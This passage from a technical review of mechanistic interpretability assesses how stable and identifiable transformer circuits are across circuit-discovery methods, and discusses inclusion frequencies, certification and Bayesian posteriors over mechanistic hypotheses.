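| Strict core's accuracy | 12.4% | Over 90% |

The choice of ablation also matters within the word-frequency study. When the researchers replaced the missing values with averages, the strict core's accuracy fell to nearly zero in the three largest models. A retention figure such as 13.7% therefore applies only to the ablation used to measure it. Neither study shows how its core would perform under the other's test.

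Chen and colleagues conclude from the 0.15% figure that finding more circuits does not lead to a common core. The percentage is a poor measure of this, because it falls whenever the union grows, even if the core stays the same. The core fell to 11 edges at the sixteenth circuit and stayed there over the last four, while the union grew from 6,732 edges to 7,382. Eleven shared edges is also more than would be expected by chance, since even three random circuits of this size would share less than one edge on average. On the other eight tasks, 20 penalised circuits share between 9 and 37 edges.

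### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11-edge core exhaustively for the smallest part that still performs IOI well. They found the three-edge circuit mentioned earlier, whose 86.7% accuracy would pass an 85% threshold but not a 90% one. Its edges form a single path. Edge e₁ runs from the input to the first MLP, e₂ from that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and e₃ from that head to the output. An attention head's value input determines what information it copies, while its query and key inputs determine which words it copies from.

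The way this circuit works may depend on zero ablation. Its head receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it should attend about equally to every word so far. The paper that introduced the IOI task, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. An IOI prompt contains the wrong name twice and the right name once, so a head that lowers every name's score in proportion to how often the name appears would favour the right one. If this is what happens, the head supports the right answer in the three-edge circuit but usually works against it in the full model. Prompts that mention the right name two or three times would test this conjecture.

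To see whether the edges are indispensable, Chen and colleagues removed them from the full model:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| e₁ | 99.9% |
| e₂ | 99.9% |
| e₃ | 99.8% |
| e₂ and e₃ | 31.6% |
| e₁ and e₃ | 31.4% |
| e₁ and e₂ | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They describe the single removals as happening within the three-edge circuit, but the other edges of the full model were still active. Inside the three-edge circuit, removing any edge would cut the only path from input to output, so its accuracy could be no better than chance.

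The single removals do support the claim that no single edge is indispensable. The model without e₁ is itself a passing circuit, as are the model without e₂ and the model without e₃. But these circuits have 32,490 edges each. All 20 sparse circuits contain all three edges, and removing the three reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing.

The pairs are more important. The full model works with any two of the three edges and fails with one or none, as in the ADDER example with a tolerance. The path alone cannot explain this, because removing any one edge already cuts the path. The edges must also interact with the rest of the model, for example through the other connections of the first MLP and of head 7. If the test were monotonic, each pair would be a blocking set, and every passing circuit would need at least two of the three edges.

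However, the results for the two name orders suggest that the test is not monotonic. In ABBA prompts, the names are ordered as in "Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to Mary", and in BABA prompts as in "John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to Mary". The three edges are the ones that Chen and colleagues barred in the search described earlier, which found sparse circuits for each order but no accurate one for the mixed task. The full model without the three edges scores only 31.2% on an equal mix of the two orders, so it cannot score above 62.4% on either one. If the sparse circuits do better than that, adding the rest of the model's edges, apart from the three, lowers their accuracy. The 31.2% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the remaining model tends to favour the wrong name.

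Chen and colleagues take the separate circuits as evidence that the three-edge core is indispensable only when IOI is treated as one task. But splitting the task by name order makes it easier, because the right answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and the second in BABA prompts. A circuit could score 100% on one order by position alone, without detecting which name is repeated. Running each circuit on the other order would test this, because a circuit that relies on position would choose the wrong name almost every time.

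The heading "absence of indispensable components" is too strong, because the search failed on the mixed task. No single edge is necessary in the full model, but the evidence for mixed IOI is consistent with at least two of the three being needed. An appendix to the same paper is closer to this view, suggesting that the edges shared across runs may be "essentially indispensable".

Searching for circuits on the mixed task while excluding one edge at a time would help settle the question. If the search found sparse, accurate circuits without e₁, without e₂ and without e₃, a report could list the three edges as an interchangeable group. If it found none, each edge would remain a plausible requirement for sparse circuits, even though the full model can perform the task without any one of them.

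## Giving each component an inclusion frequency

A component's inclusion frequency is the share of runs or settings in which a search selects it. This gives more detail than a core, which only sorts components as in or out. The idea comes from stability selection, a statistical method that Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010. Methods for choosing predictive variables often select different variables when the data changes slightly. Stability selection runs such a method on many random subsamples of a dataset, counts how often it chooses each variable, and keeps the variables whose frequency exceeds a threshold.

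### A frequency depends on what varies

The four-component network needs a and at least one of b and c, while d does nothing. Its components have different frequencies depending on which circuits one counts:

| Circuits counted | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six passing circuits | 100% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| The two minimal circuits | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Greedy searches on different prompts, always trying to remove c before b | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

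Adding or removing d never changes whether a circuit passes, so exactly half of all passing circuits contain d. Any other component that does nothing would also have an inclusion frequency of 50%. Useful components can have almost the same frequency. If the network had ten interchangeable components in place of b and c, it would need a and at least one of the ten, and each of the ten would appear in 512 of every 1,023 passing circuits, or 50.05%.

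In the last row, b looks indispensable because the prompts varied but the search order did not. With random search orders, b and c would each have a frequency of 50%, as in the second row. Reporting that b has a frequency of 100% is therefore incomplete without saying whether the data, the prompt wording, the random seed or the analyst's settings varied.

Frequencies also don't show which components occur together. If half the runs return {a,b} and half return {a,c}, then a scores 100% and b and c each score 50%. The scores are the same if half the runs return {a,b,c} and half return {a}, although {a} fails the test. Anyone who publishes frequencies should also publish the circuits used to calculate them.

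### How much EAP-IG circuits vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this kind of variation for EAP-IG, a popular refinement of edge attribution patching (EAP). Plain EAP multiplies the slope of the output at one input by the change in an edge's value. EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the slope over several points between the clean prompt and the corrupted one. They treat each edge as having a true average effect over all prompts of a task, which a dataset is used to estimate. Applying a cut-off to the estimates gives a circuit.

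They first computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small by patching each edge on each prompt. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For plain EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error to about 5% of the mean for the exact effects and 10% for EAP's estimates, but circuits can still be unstable because a small error can move many closely ranked edges across the cut-off.

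Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how circuits respond to changes in the data. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They then ran the whole discovery procedure on each dataset. In a second experiment, they used newly generated datasets. The table gives the average edge overlap between circuits and how often a circuit's prediction differed from the full model's. "Greater-than" is the task of completing a span of years with a later year.

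| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Disagreement, bootstrap | Disagreement, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% | 24% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 21% | 18% |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% | 3% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% | 15% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 69% | 22% |
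| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% | 6% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% | 77% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 75% | 74% |

The average overlap under the bootstrap is 0.561. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight rows meets this standard.

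They read the higher overlap on new datasets (0.790 on average, and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts) as a sign that the mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. That reading is doubtful because, under i.i.d. sampling, the bootstrap should imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the two overlap columns should be similar. In Llama-3.2-1B, the disagreement on IOI also falls from 66% to 15%, which suggests the two experiments differed in something else, such as the number or type of prompts.

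Many of the Llama circuits would also fail any reasonable faithfulness threshold. Frequencies computed from circuits that get most prompts wrong show what EAP-IG tends to select, but they are little help in finding what circuits that pass the threshold have in common.

Changing the analyst's settings had larger effects than resampling. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant of the method gave a circuit with an overlap of 0.071 with the median circuit. For the greater-than task, another variant gave an overlap of 0.086. These figures look worse than they are because the circuits are tiny. The first is one shared edge out of 14, and the second is three out of 35. Two seven-edge circuits that differ by a single edge have an overlap of only 0.75.

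Méloux and colleagues also varied the data and the settings together, which produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 94 in at least 30% of them. The paper's list of the most frequent edges shows only four in more than 80%. The top edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%, so the strict core of these circuits is empty. The frequencies still distinguish edges that appear in most circuits from edges that appear in almost none.

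As Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, this instability does not prove non-identifiability.

### A different estimator and separate templates

In a reply, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, blame part of the instability on the way EAP-IG computes its scores. Suppose the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps. Let a_k be an edge's value at step k, and g_k the slope of the output with respect to that value. Then

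EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP score = Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Their alternative, CEAP, uses conductance, which weights each slope by how much the edge's value changed during that step. EAP-IG weights all the slopes equally.

Their counterexample shows why this matters. The output is the sum of contributions from two signals, and the input moves in three equal stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
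|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in signal 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Slope of output for signal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Contribution of signal 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Change in signal 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Slope of output for signal 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Contribution of signal 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

CEAP scores the signals at 2/3 and 1, their true contributions. EAP-IG multiplies each signal's total change by its average slope, which gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 for signal 1 and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for signal 2 and so reverses their order. (The paper prints 10/3 and 3 because it drops a factor of 1/3 from both, but the order is the same.) Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks signals correctly when the output is a sum of this kind.

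A more accurate ranking isn't necessarily more stable, so the claim about stability depends on Wu and colleagues' experiments. For each prompt template, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, using two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on the same three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about equally faithful. This is decent evidence that a better estimator helps, but it doesn't show how much of the instability in the table above would disappear, because they did not repeat the bootstrap or test the Llama models.

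Analysing each template separately removes another source of variation. Suppose an edge scores 1 on template A and 0 on template B, and the cut-off is 0.5. In a dataset that is half A and half B, the edge's average score is exactly at the cut-off, so about half of the resamples will include it. Its frequency is 100% when resampling only A and 0% when resampling only B. The pooled 50% comes from variation in the mix of templates across resamples, not from uncertainty about the edge's score on either template.

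Real circuits depend on templates in this way. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts, and the prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but barely between groups. In one case, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". The model's preference for the right verb form fell from 0.12 to −0.22, so it favoured the wrong form.

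They infer that models use redundant algorithms for different templates, and that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. Low edge overlap can't establish the first claim, since the copying circuits for common and rare words shared few edges and still transferred well. The failure with the teachers is better evidence, but it comes from a single pair of prompts. They seem right that a comprehensive circuit may be unattainable, because better scoring reduces the variation from resampling, but variation from rephrasing remains and can only be reported template by template.

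### CIRCUS

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applies stability selection to the analyst's settings and leaves the data alone. The method has four steps:

1. Build an attribution graph for one prompt and one target word. Its nodes include features from a transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs that is easier to read, and the weight of an edge is the direct effect of one node on another.
2. Prune the graph under B different settings. A setting is a pair of thresholds. For example, (0.8, 0.98) keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the influence, and the most influential edges until they account for 98%.
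3. Give each edge the score s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B.
4. Sort the edges into tiers. The core has s(e) = 1, contingent edges have scores from 0.5 up to 1, and edges below 0.5 count as noise.

The settings must not be nested. Under (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), each setting keeps everything the one before it kept. The core is then just the output of the strictest setting, and s(e) shows only how lenient a setting must be to keep e. Parekh avoids this by crossing the thresholds. The setting (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes and most of their edges, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps many nodes but fewer of their edges, so neither result contains the other. A full grid of thresholds does not solve the problem, because it includes a strictest pair, and that pair alone determines the core if loosening a threshold only ever adds edges. This matters for Parekh's analysis of the score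 distribution, which uses a five-by-five grid.

The main test used simple factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. "Weight kept" is the core's share of the total absolute edge weight. The next two columns count the prompts on which the core kept more weight than an equal number of other edges from the union of all the pruned graphs.

| Model and settings | Weight kept | Beats top edges by influence | Beats random edges | Core equals one setting's output |
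|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 3 nested | 81.7% | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemma, 5 crossed | 82.2% | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 crossed | 80.8% | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 88.6% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 5 crossed | 88.3% | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 crossed | 89.2% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Crossing settings produces cores that no single setting would give. The core is about 40 times smaller than the union, and the extra computation adds only 5.5% to the running time. But weight kept is a poor measure of explanatory power, because simply picking the heaviest edges would maximise it. On Gemma with five crossed settings, the core did not even beat random edges on most prompts.

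Activation patching is a better test. For 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with their values from a prompt that has a different answer, and measured how far the model's scores shifted towards that answer:

| Nodes patched | Average shift |
|---|---|
| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |
| Core | 19.4 |
| Random nodes, same number | 6.8 |
| Nodes matched on influence, same number | 1.6 |

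The core's nodes clearly have more effect than either control. Oddly, the matched nodes did worse than random ones, although influence is supposed to predict effect. The result may also not be evidence about crossing. An appendix on three settings reports the same advantage over matched nodes, 17.8, and in the rest of the paper the core with three settings is the nested one. If the patching used that core, it shows that one strict threshold finds influential nodes.

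The same appendix reports a rank correlation of only 0.29 between an edge's stability and the approximate effect of ablating it. With three settings, s(e) can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and so many ties limit what a correlation can show. Still, 0.29 is too weak to infer an edge's causal importance from its stability. The appendix also reports that edges kept by all 25 settings in the grid have about 70 times the average influence of edges kept by only one, but some gap is expected because the settings select edges by influence.

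Calling the lowest tier "noise" is also misleading, because interchangeable edges can each score below 0.5, just as they can all be missing from a majority core.

### Bootstrap filtering of edges

A frequency can also be used to filter edges before building a circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that some edges get a positive EAP-IG score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 and 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. The sign matters because it shows whether an edge helps (positive) or hinders (negative) the model on the task.

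Their filter computes each edge's score on τ bootstrap datasets, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores, and forms the interval

μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ

It keeps the edge if the whole interval is on one side of a threshold. The method used ten datasets.

This interval measures the error of the simulation, not the uncertainty about the edge. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a full-sized dataset, so σ by itself estimates the standard error, which is how much the edge's score would vary if one collected new prompts. Dividing σ by √τ gives the error in μ as an estimate of the average over infinitely many bootstrap runs. Running more resamples shrinks this error toward zero, even with no new prompts.

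An edge with μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.10 has a standard error as large as its score. With a threshold of zero, its sign is uncertain, because the interval μ ± 1.96σ runs from −0.10 to 0.30. Dividing σ by √τ, with τ = 10, narrows the interval to 0.04 to 0.16, so the edge passes. With ten runs, the filter keeps any edge whose μ is more than 0.62σ from zero. If the scores are normally distributed, an edge at that limit has the wrong sign in about 27% of resamples. With enough runs, every edge passes unless its average is exactly at the threshold. Dropping the √τ fixes this. So does using the range that covers the middle 95% of the bootstrap scores, but that needs hundreds of runs instead of ten.

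The filter can still be useful as a heuristic, though Nikankin and colleagues report mixed results. On validation data, it improved scores for all six combinations of model and task on a measure that rewards finding helpful edges. On a measure of how closely the circuit tracks the full model, it made four of the six worse, and for IOI in Qwen-2.5 the distance from the model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Components that hinder a task are part of how the model behaves, so a filter that helps find helpful edges can make the circuit track the model less closely.

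### What Certified Circuits guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use inclusion frequencies to certify whether components belong in a circuit. They delete each example from a dataset with probability p, run a discovery method on the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as in the circuit if its frequency is above a threshold τ (here a share, such as 0.95), and as out if its frequency is below 1 − τ. Otherwise they abstain, and the circuit omits the component. They correct for the number of components, so that all the decisions are correct at once with 99.9% confidence.

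The guarantee covers any dataset that one can reach by adding, removing or replacing at most r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Suppose the procedure deletes each image with probability p = 0.6, and someone replaces one image. The replacement makes no difference in the 60% of runs that delete that image, so it can change the outcome of at most 40% of runs. A component with a frequency above τ = 95% will therefore stay above 55%, which is still a majority. After r replacements, the share of unaffected runs is at least pʳ, so the component keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula. With these values r is 1, the setting Anani and colleagues used for their main results on images.

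The proof thus guarantees only that each certified component's majority vote stays the same, which is narrower than the paper's claim that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged". A component that falls from 96% to 56% keeps its majority but no longer reaches the 95% threshold, so someone who repeated the procedure on the new dataset would leave it out. Components on which the procedure abstained have no guarantee and could enter the circuit.

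For language tasks, Anani and colleagues report guarantees against up to 59 changes to a dataset of 100 prompts. Guarantees this large require p = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run and no prompts in 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a run without prompts selected nothing, no component's frequency could exceed 63%, which is below the lowest threshold used, 85%. The guarantees therefore depend on what the procedure does with an empty dataset.

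The table compares certified circuits with the best circuits the same discovery methods found without certification. IOI-Hard is a longer version of IOI, and its last row uses prompts with extra distractions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong.

| Test | Model and method | Accuracy: full model | Accuracy: standard / certified circuit | Components kept: standard / certified |
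|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-101, neurons | 78% | 83% / 95% | 70% / 34% |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-101, neurons | 7% | 60% / 94% | 40% / 34% |
| IOI | GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | 100% | 100% / 100% | 30% / 13% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | 100% | 100% / 100% | 4% / 1% |
| IOI-Hard, distractions | GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | 79% | 85% / 91% | 30% / 30% |

The smaller language circuits are the most convincing result, although certification had an advantage there because the table shows the best of nine combinations of p and τ for each test. The image results do not show that certified circuits explain the model better. Each circuit belongs to one class, such as crocodiles, and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100%. A circuit that is right 94% of the time on images that the network gets right 7% of the time is also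 very unfaithful to the network.

### Why a stable component may be neither important nor unique

A search can be stable and still select useless components. A method that ignored the task and always returned the same edges would give each of those edges a frequency of 100%. Wu and colleagues checked for this by measuring faithfulness as well as overlap. More realistically, a method told to keep three of the toy network's four components might return {a,b,d} on every dataset.

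Components in passing circuits can also have a high frequency but little individual effect. For example, all 20 of the sparse IOI circuits found by Chen and colleagues share three edges, but removing any one of these edges from the full model has almost no effect. Conversely, b and c each have a frequency of only 50% under random search orders, but the network needs at least one of them. Establishing importance therefore requires ablation, including joint removals.

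A high frequency also doesn't rule out other circuits. The greedy search that always tries c first finds only {a,b}, even though {a,c} is also valid. As a result, b would pass any bootstrap test and qualify for any certificate of robustness to changes in the data.

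## Placing a probability distribution over hypotheses

An inclusion frequency describes how a search behaves. Someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation usually wants the probability that it is right, given the experiments so far. Bayes' rule gives this:

P(H | results) = P(results | H) × P(H) / P(results)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before the experiments. P(results | H) is the likelihood, the probability of these results if H is true. P(H | results) is the posterior, the probability of H given the results. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every hypothesis and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

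### What a posterior needs

The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive, but several circuits can pass at once. In the four-component network, {a,b} and {a,c} both pass, so "this circuit passes" has probability 1 for each, and the two probabilities sum to 2 instead of 1. The hypotheses must instead be rival claims about how the whole network depends on its parts, such as "only b carries the signal" and "either b or c is enough". Eight components form only 256 circuits, but a behaviour could depend on them in about 5.6 × 10²² ways, even assuming that adding a component never breaks the behaviour. The field also lacks a standard way to write such claims down. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, point out that it has no shared formal representation of what circuits compute.

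A common prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose each hypothesis lists the edges that a behaviour depends on in GPT-2 small. Naming three of the 32,491 edges takes about 42 bits and naming eleven takes about 140, so the prior odds favour a given three-edge hypothesis over a given eleven-edge one by about 2⁹⁷ to 1. A yes-or-no experiment with a 5% error rate changes the odds by a factor of 19 at most, so overcoming the prior odds would take at least 23 such results, all favouring the longer hypothesis.

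The likelihood must include an error rate because the effect of an ablation varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose removing an edge lowers the right answer's score by 1 on average, and the effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The drop is then below 0.25 on about 7% of prompts, so a single-prompt test that counts such drops as "no effect" has an error rate of about 7%.

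Averaging over 100 prompts almost eliminates this error but leaves systematic ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) adds that ablating everything outside a circuit takes a model far from its normal operating range, while removing a few components from an intact model disturbs it only mildly. The two kinds of test therefore need different error rates. One result can shift the odds by a factor of 19 if the error rate is 5%, but by only 2.3 if it is 30%.

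### A worked posterior

Suppose researchers know that the four-component network needs a, and they have three hypotheses about the rest: "only b" carries the signal, "only c" does, or "either" is enough. The hypotheses have equal priors, and each test gives the wrong result 5% of the time. The researchers remove b, and the behaviour persists. They then restore b and remove c, and the behaviour persists again.

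| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of surviving without b | Chance of surviving without c | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only b" | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| "Only c" | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| "Either" | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 |

Multiplying the two chances for each hypothesis gives 0.0475, 0.0475 and 0.9025, and dividing these products by their sum, 0.9975, gives the posteriors. After the first test alone, the probability of "only b" had fallen to 0.026 and the other two had risen to 0.487 each.

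A fourth hypothesis, "backup", says that b carries the signal in ordinary runs and c takes over only when b is missing. If researchers can only ablate b, c or both and observe whether the behaviour survives, "backup" predicts the same results as "either". With priors of 0.25 each, the posteriors are 0.475 each for "backup" and "either", and 0.025 each for "only b" and "only c".

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why more testing would not help:

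posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio between "either" and "backup" is 1 for every available test, so prior odds of 3 to 1 remain 3 to 1 after any number of ablations. This is what He and colleagues call an information distance of zero.

A new measurement can distinguish "either", which predicts that c is on in an undisturbed run, from "backup", which predicts that it is off. Seeing c on, with the same 5% error rate, would favour "either" by 19 to 1.

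Hu and colleagues give a similar example from neuroscience. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity was displaced but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. These results suggest that the two halves are partly redundant and can restore each other. The experimenters could see the recovery because they recorded the neurons as well as the movement.

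### Choosing the next experiment

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution, in bits. The expected information gain of an experiment is the average amount by which its result would reduce the entropy. For a yes-or-no test with error rate ε,

gain = H₂(p) − H₂(ε), where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the current probability that the behaviour survives, averaged over the hypotheses. For the three original hypotheses, the gains are:

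| Next test | Gain at the start | Gain after the behaviour survives without b |
|---|---|---|
| Remove b | 0.65 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Remove c | 0.65 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Remove b and c together | 0 | 0 |

Removing both has no value as a test because all three hypotheses predict failure. Removing c is the best second test because "only c" and "either", which have nearly all the probability after the first test, predict different results.

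*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) applies this formula to a puzzle about hidden logic circuits, with up to 3,924 hypotheses, 24 possible questions and an assumed error rate of 1%. It merges hypotheses that give the same answer to every question, so any two that remain differ on at least one question. This rule would also merge "either" and "backup" until a test that separates them is available.

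In the puzzle, all the hypotheses consistent with the answers so far remain equally probable. Explanations of a network also remain equally probable if they start with equal priors and pass the same tests with the same error rate. The posterior then adds no information to a list of the explanations that pass. The posterior can rank them only if their priors differ or if some predicted the results more accurately than others.

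No published study appears to use expected information gain to choose patching experiments. This would require deriving a prediction from each hypothesis for each candidate experiment, which is easy for three hypotheses but not for the full set of hypotheses about a transformer.

### Single components and whole mechanisms

A component's marginal probability is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that include it. Like inclusion frequencies, marginals do not show which components occur together. Suppose exactly one member of each of ten pairs carries a signal, and the 1,024 possible hypotheses are equally likely. Every component then has a marginal of 50%, but including each component independently with that probability would select exactly one member of every pair only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

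Keeping the joint distribution also allows model averaging, in which each hypothesis contributes to a prediction in proportion to its posterior:

P(outcome | results) = Σ P(outcome | H) × P(H | results)

In the worked example with three hypotheses, the chance that the behaviour survives another removal of b is 0.907. Using only the most probable hypothesis would give 0.95.

### Bayesian learning of causal graphs

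Researchers who infer causal graphs from data have the most experience with posteriors of this kind. Nir Friedman and Daphne Koller set out a Bayesian treatment in 2003. Many recent methods use variational inference, which replaces the intractable posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to maximise

expected log-likelihood under q − KL(q ‖ prior)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. *Scalable Variational Causal Discovery Unconstrained by Acyclicity* (2024) uses an objective of this form for whole graphs.

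In *SVI-DAG*, Zinage (2026) tested how much the prior matters, using 1,000 simulated observations of two variables, the first of which causes the second. The direction of causation is identifiable from the observations when the data are nonlinear, but not when they are linear.

| Data | Result with a strong prior for the wrong direction | Result with a strong prior for the right direction |
|---|---|---|
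| Linear | 84.7% on the wrong direction | 83.2% on the right direction |
| Nonlinear | 86.4% on no link at all | 95.2% on the right direction |

In the linear row, as with "either" against "backup", the posterior mostly repeats the prior. With a neutral prior, the two directions came out about equally probable. The result for nonlinear data and a wrong prior is stranger, because the variables are linked. A thousand observations should normally outweigh a prior that gives the correct arrow a probability of only 1%, unless the link is weak, so the approximation may be part of the cause.

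Zinage also shows why accurate probabilities for individual edges are not enough. On graphs with 20 variables, treating the edges as independent hardly changed the accuracy of these probabilities (the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.078, compared with 0.077 for the full method). On smaller linear graphs, the full method gave some probability to an average of 6% of the graphs in the true Markov equivalence class. Two other versions gave probability to none of them: one treated the edges as independent, and the other modelled the dependence between edges but had no informative prior.

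A figure of 6% is not impressive, and real data are harder still. Zinage compared six Bayesian methods on a standard dataset of 11 signalling molecules in cells, with 18 accepted causal links. The methods averaged between 19.7 and 40.7 missing, extra or reversed links, while a graph with no links would have made only 18 errors. Researchers studying a neural network have an advantage because they know its full graph and can set any node, but a transformer has thousands of times as many components.

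### What exists for neural networks

Nobody appears to have published a full posterior over the circuits of a transformer. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* instead uses non-Bayesian tests of whether a given circuit preserves the model's behaviour, localises it and is minimal. These tests can reject a circuit, but they do not give the relative probabilities of the circuits they do not reject. Parekh compares the edge frequencies in CIRCUS to posterior inclusion probabilities but says that they are not a posterior over pruning strategies. Three other kinds of number come close to a posterior or are easy to mistake for one.

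#### Learned mask probabilities

Some circuit searches, such as DiscoGP, learn a probability for each edge. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, also treats circuit discovery as an optimisation problem that gradient-based pruning can solve. A learned value of 95% need not be the probability that the edge belongs to the mechanism.

This reading has some theoretical support. Gates of this kind come from work on shrinking networks. In the version that *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes, gradient descent adjusts the chance that a random gate is exactly zero. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (2017) shows that the training objective is "a close surrogate" to a variational bound with a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a continuous distribution.

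The DiscoGP objective lacks the entropy term needed to fit a variational posterior q over circuits. For independent gates, KL(q ‖ prior) is a penalty on the expected number of edges minus the entropy of q, plus a constant. DiscoGP has the size penalty but not the entropy term, which would reward q for remaining uncertain. Without that term, if gates are strictly on or off, the expected loss is linear in each gate's probability, so some optimal solution has every probability equal to 0 or 1.

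In the four-component network, for example, suppose the loss is 10 times the probability that the circuit fails, plus the expected number of components. Keeping a and b for certain gives a loss of 2, as does keeping a and c. Keeping a for certain and b and c with a probability of 50% each gives a loss of 4.5, because the circuit then fails a quarter of the time. Training therefore favours keeping either b or c for certain, depending on where it starts. An intermediate probability may mean only that training stopped early.

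Adding the entropy term would not fix this. Suppose the true posterior is split equally between the circuits {a,b} and {a,c}. If q always included a and used independent 50% gates for b and c, it would put a quarter of its probability on {a}, which has zero probability under the posterior. Variational inference strongly penalises putting probability where the posterior has none, so q would concentrate on one of the two circuits.

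The size penalty is also hard to defend as a prior. In a true variational objective, a penalty of λ per edge corresponds to a prior probability of 1/(1 + e^λ) that the edge is on. DiscoGP divides its penalty by the number of edges, so a total weight of 1 in GPT-2 small would imply a prior of almost exactly 50% per edge, which is too high for anyone who expects a sparse circuit. Researchers choose the weight to get circuits of a useful size.

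#### The coherence score

Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, proposes a score for how coherently a circuit works on one input:

EICS = E / (1 + C)

C measures inconsistency. For each edge, it compares the receiver's actual activation with the activation predicted from the sender alone, using the slope of the receiver's function. E estimates how much more information the whole circuit transmits than its parts do separately, and is zero if the parts transmit more. The score is at least 0 and less than 1, and computing it requires only one forward pass plus some derivatives.

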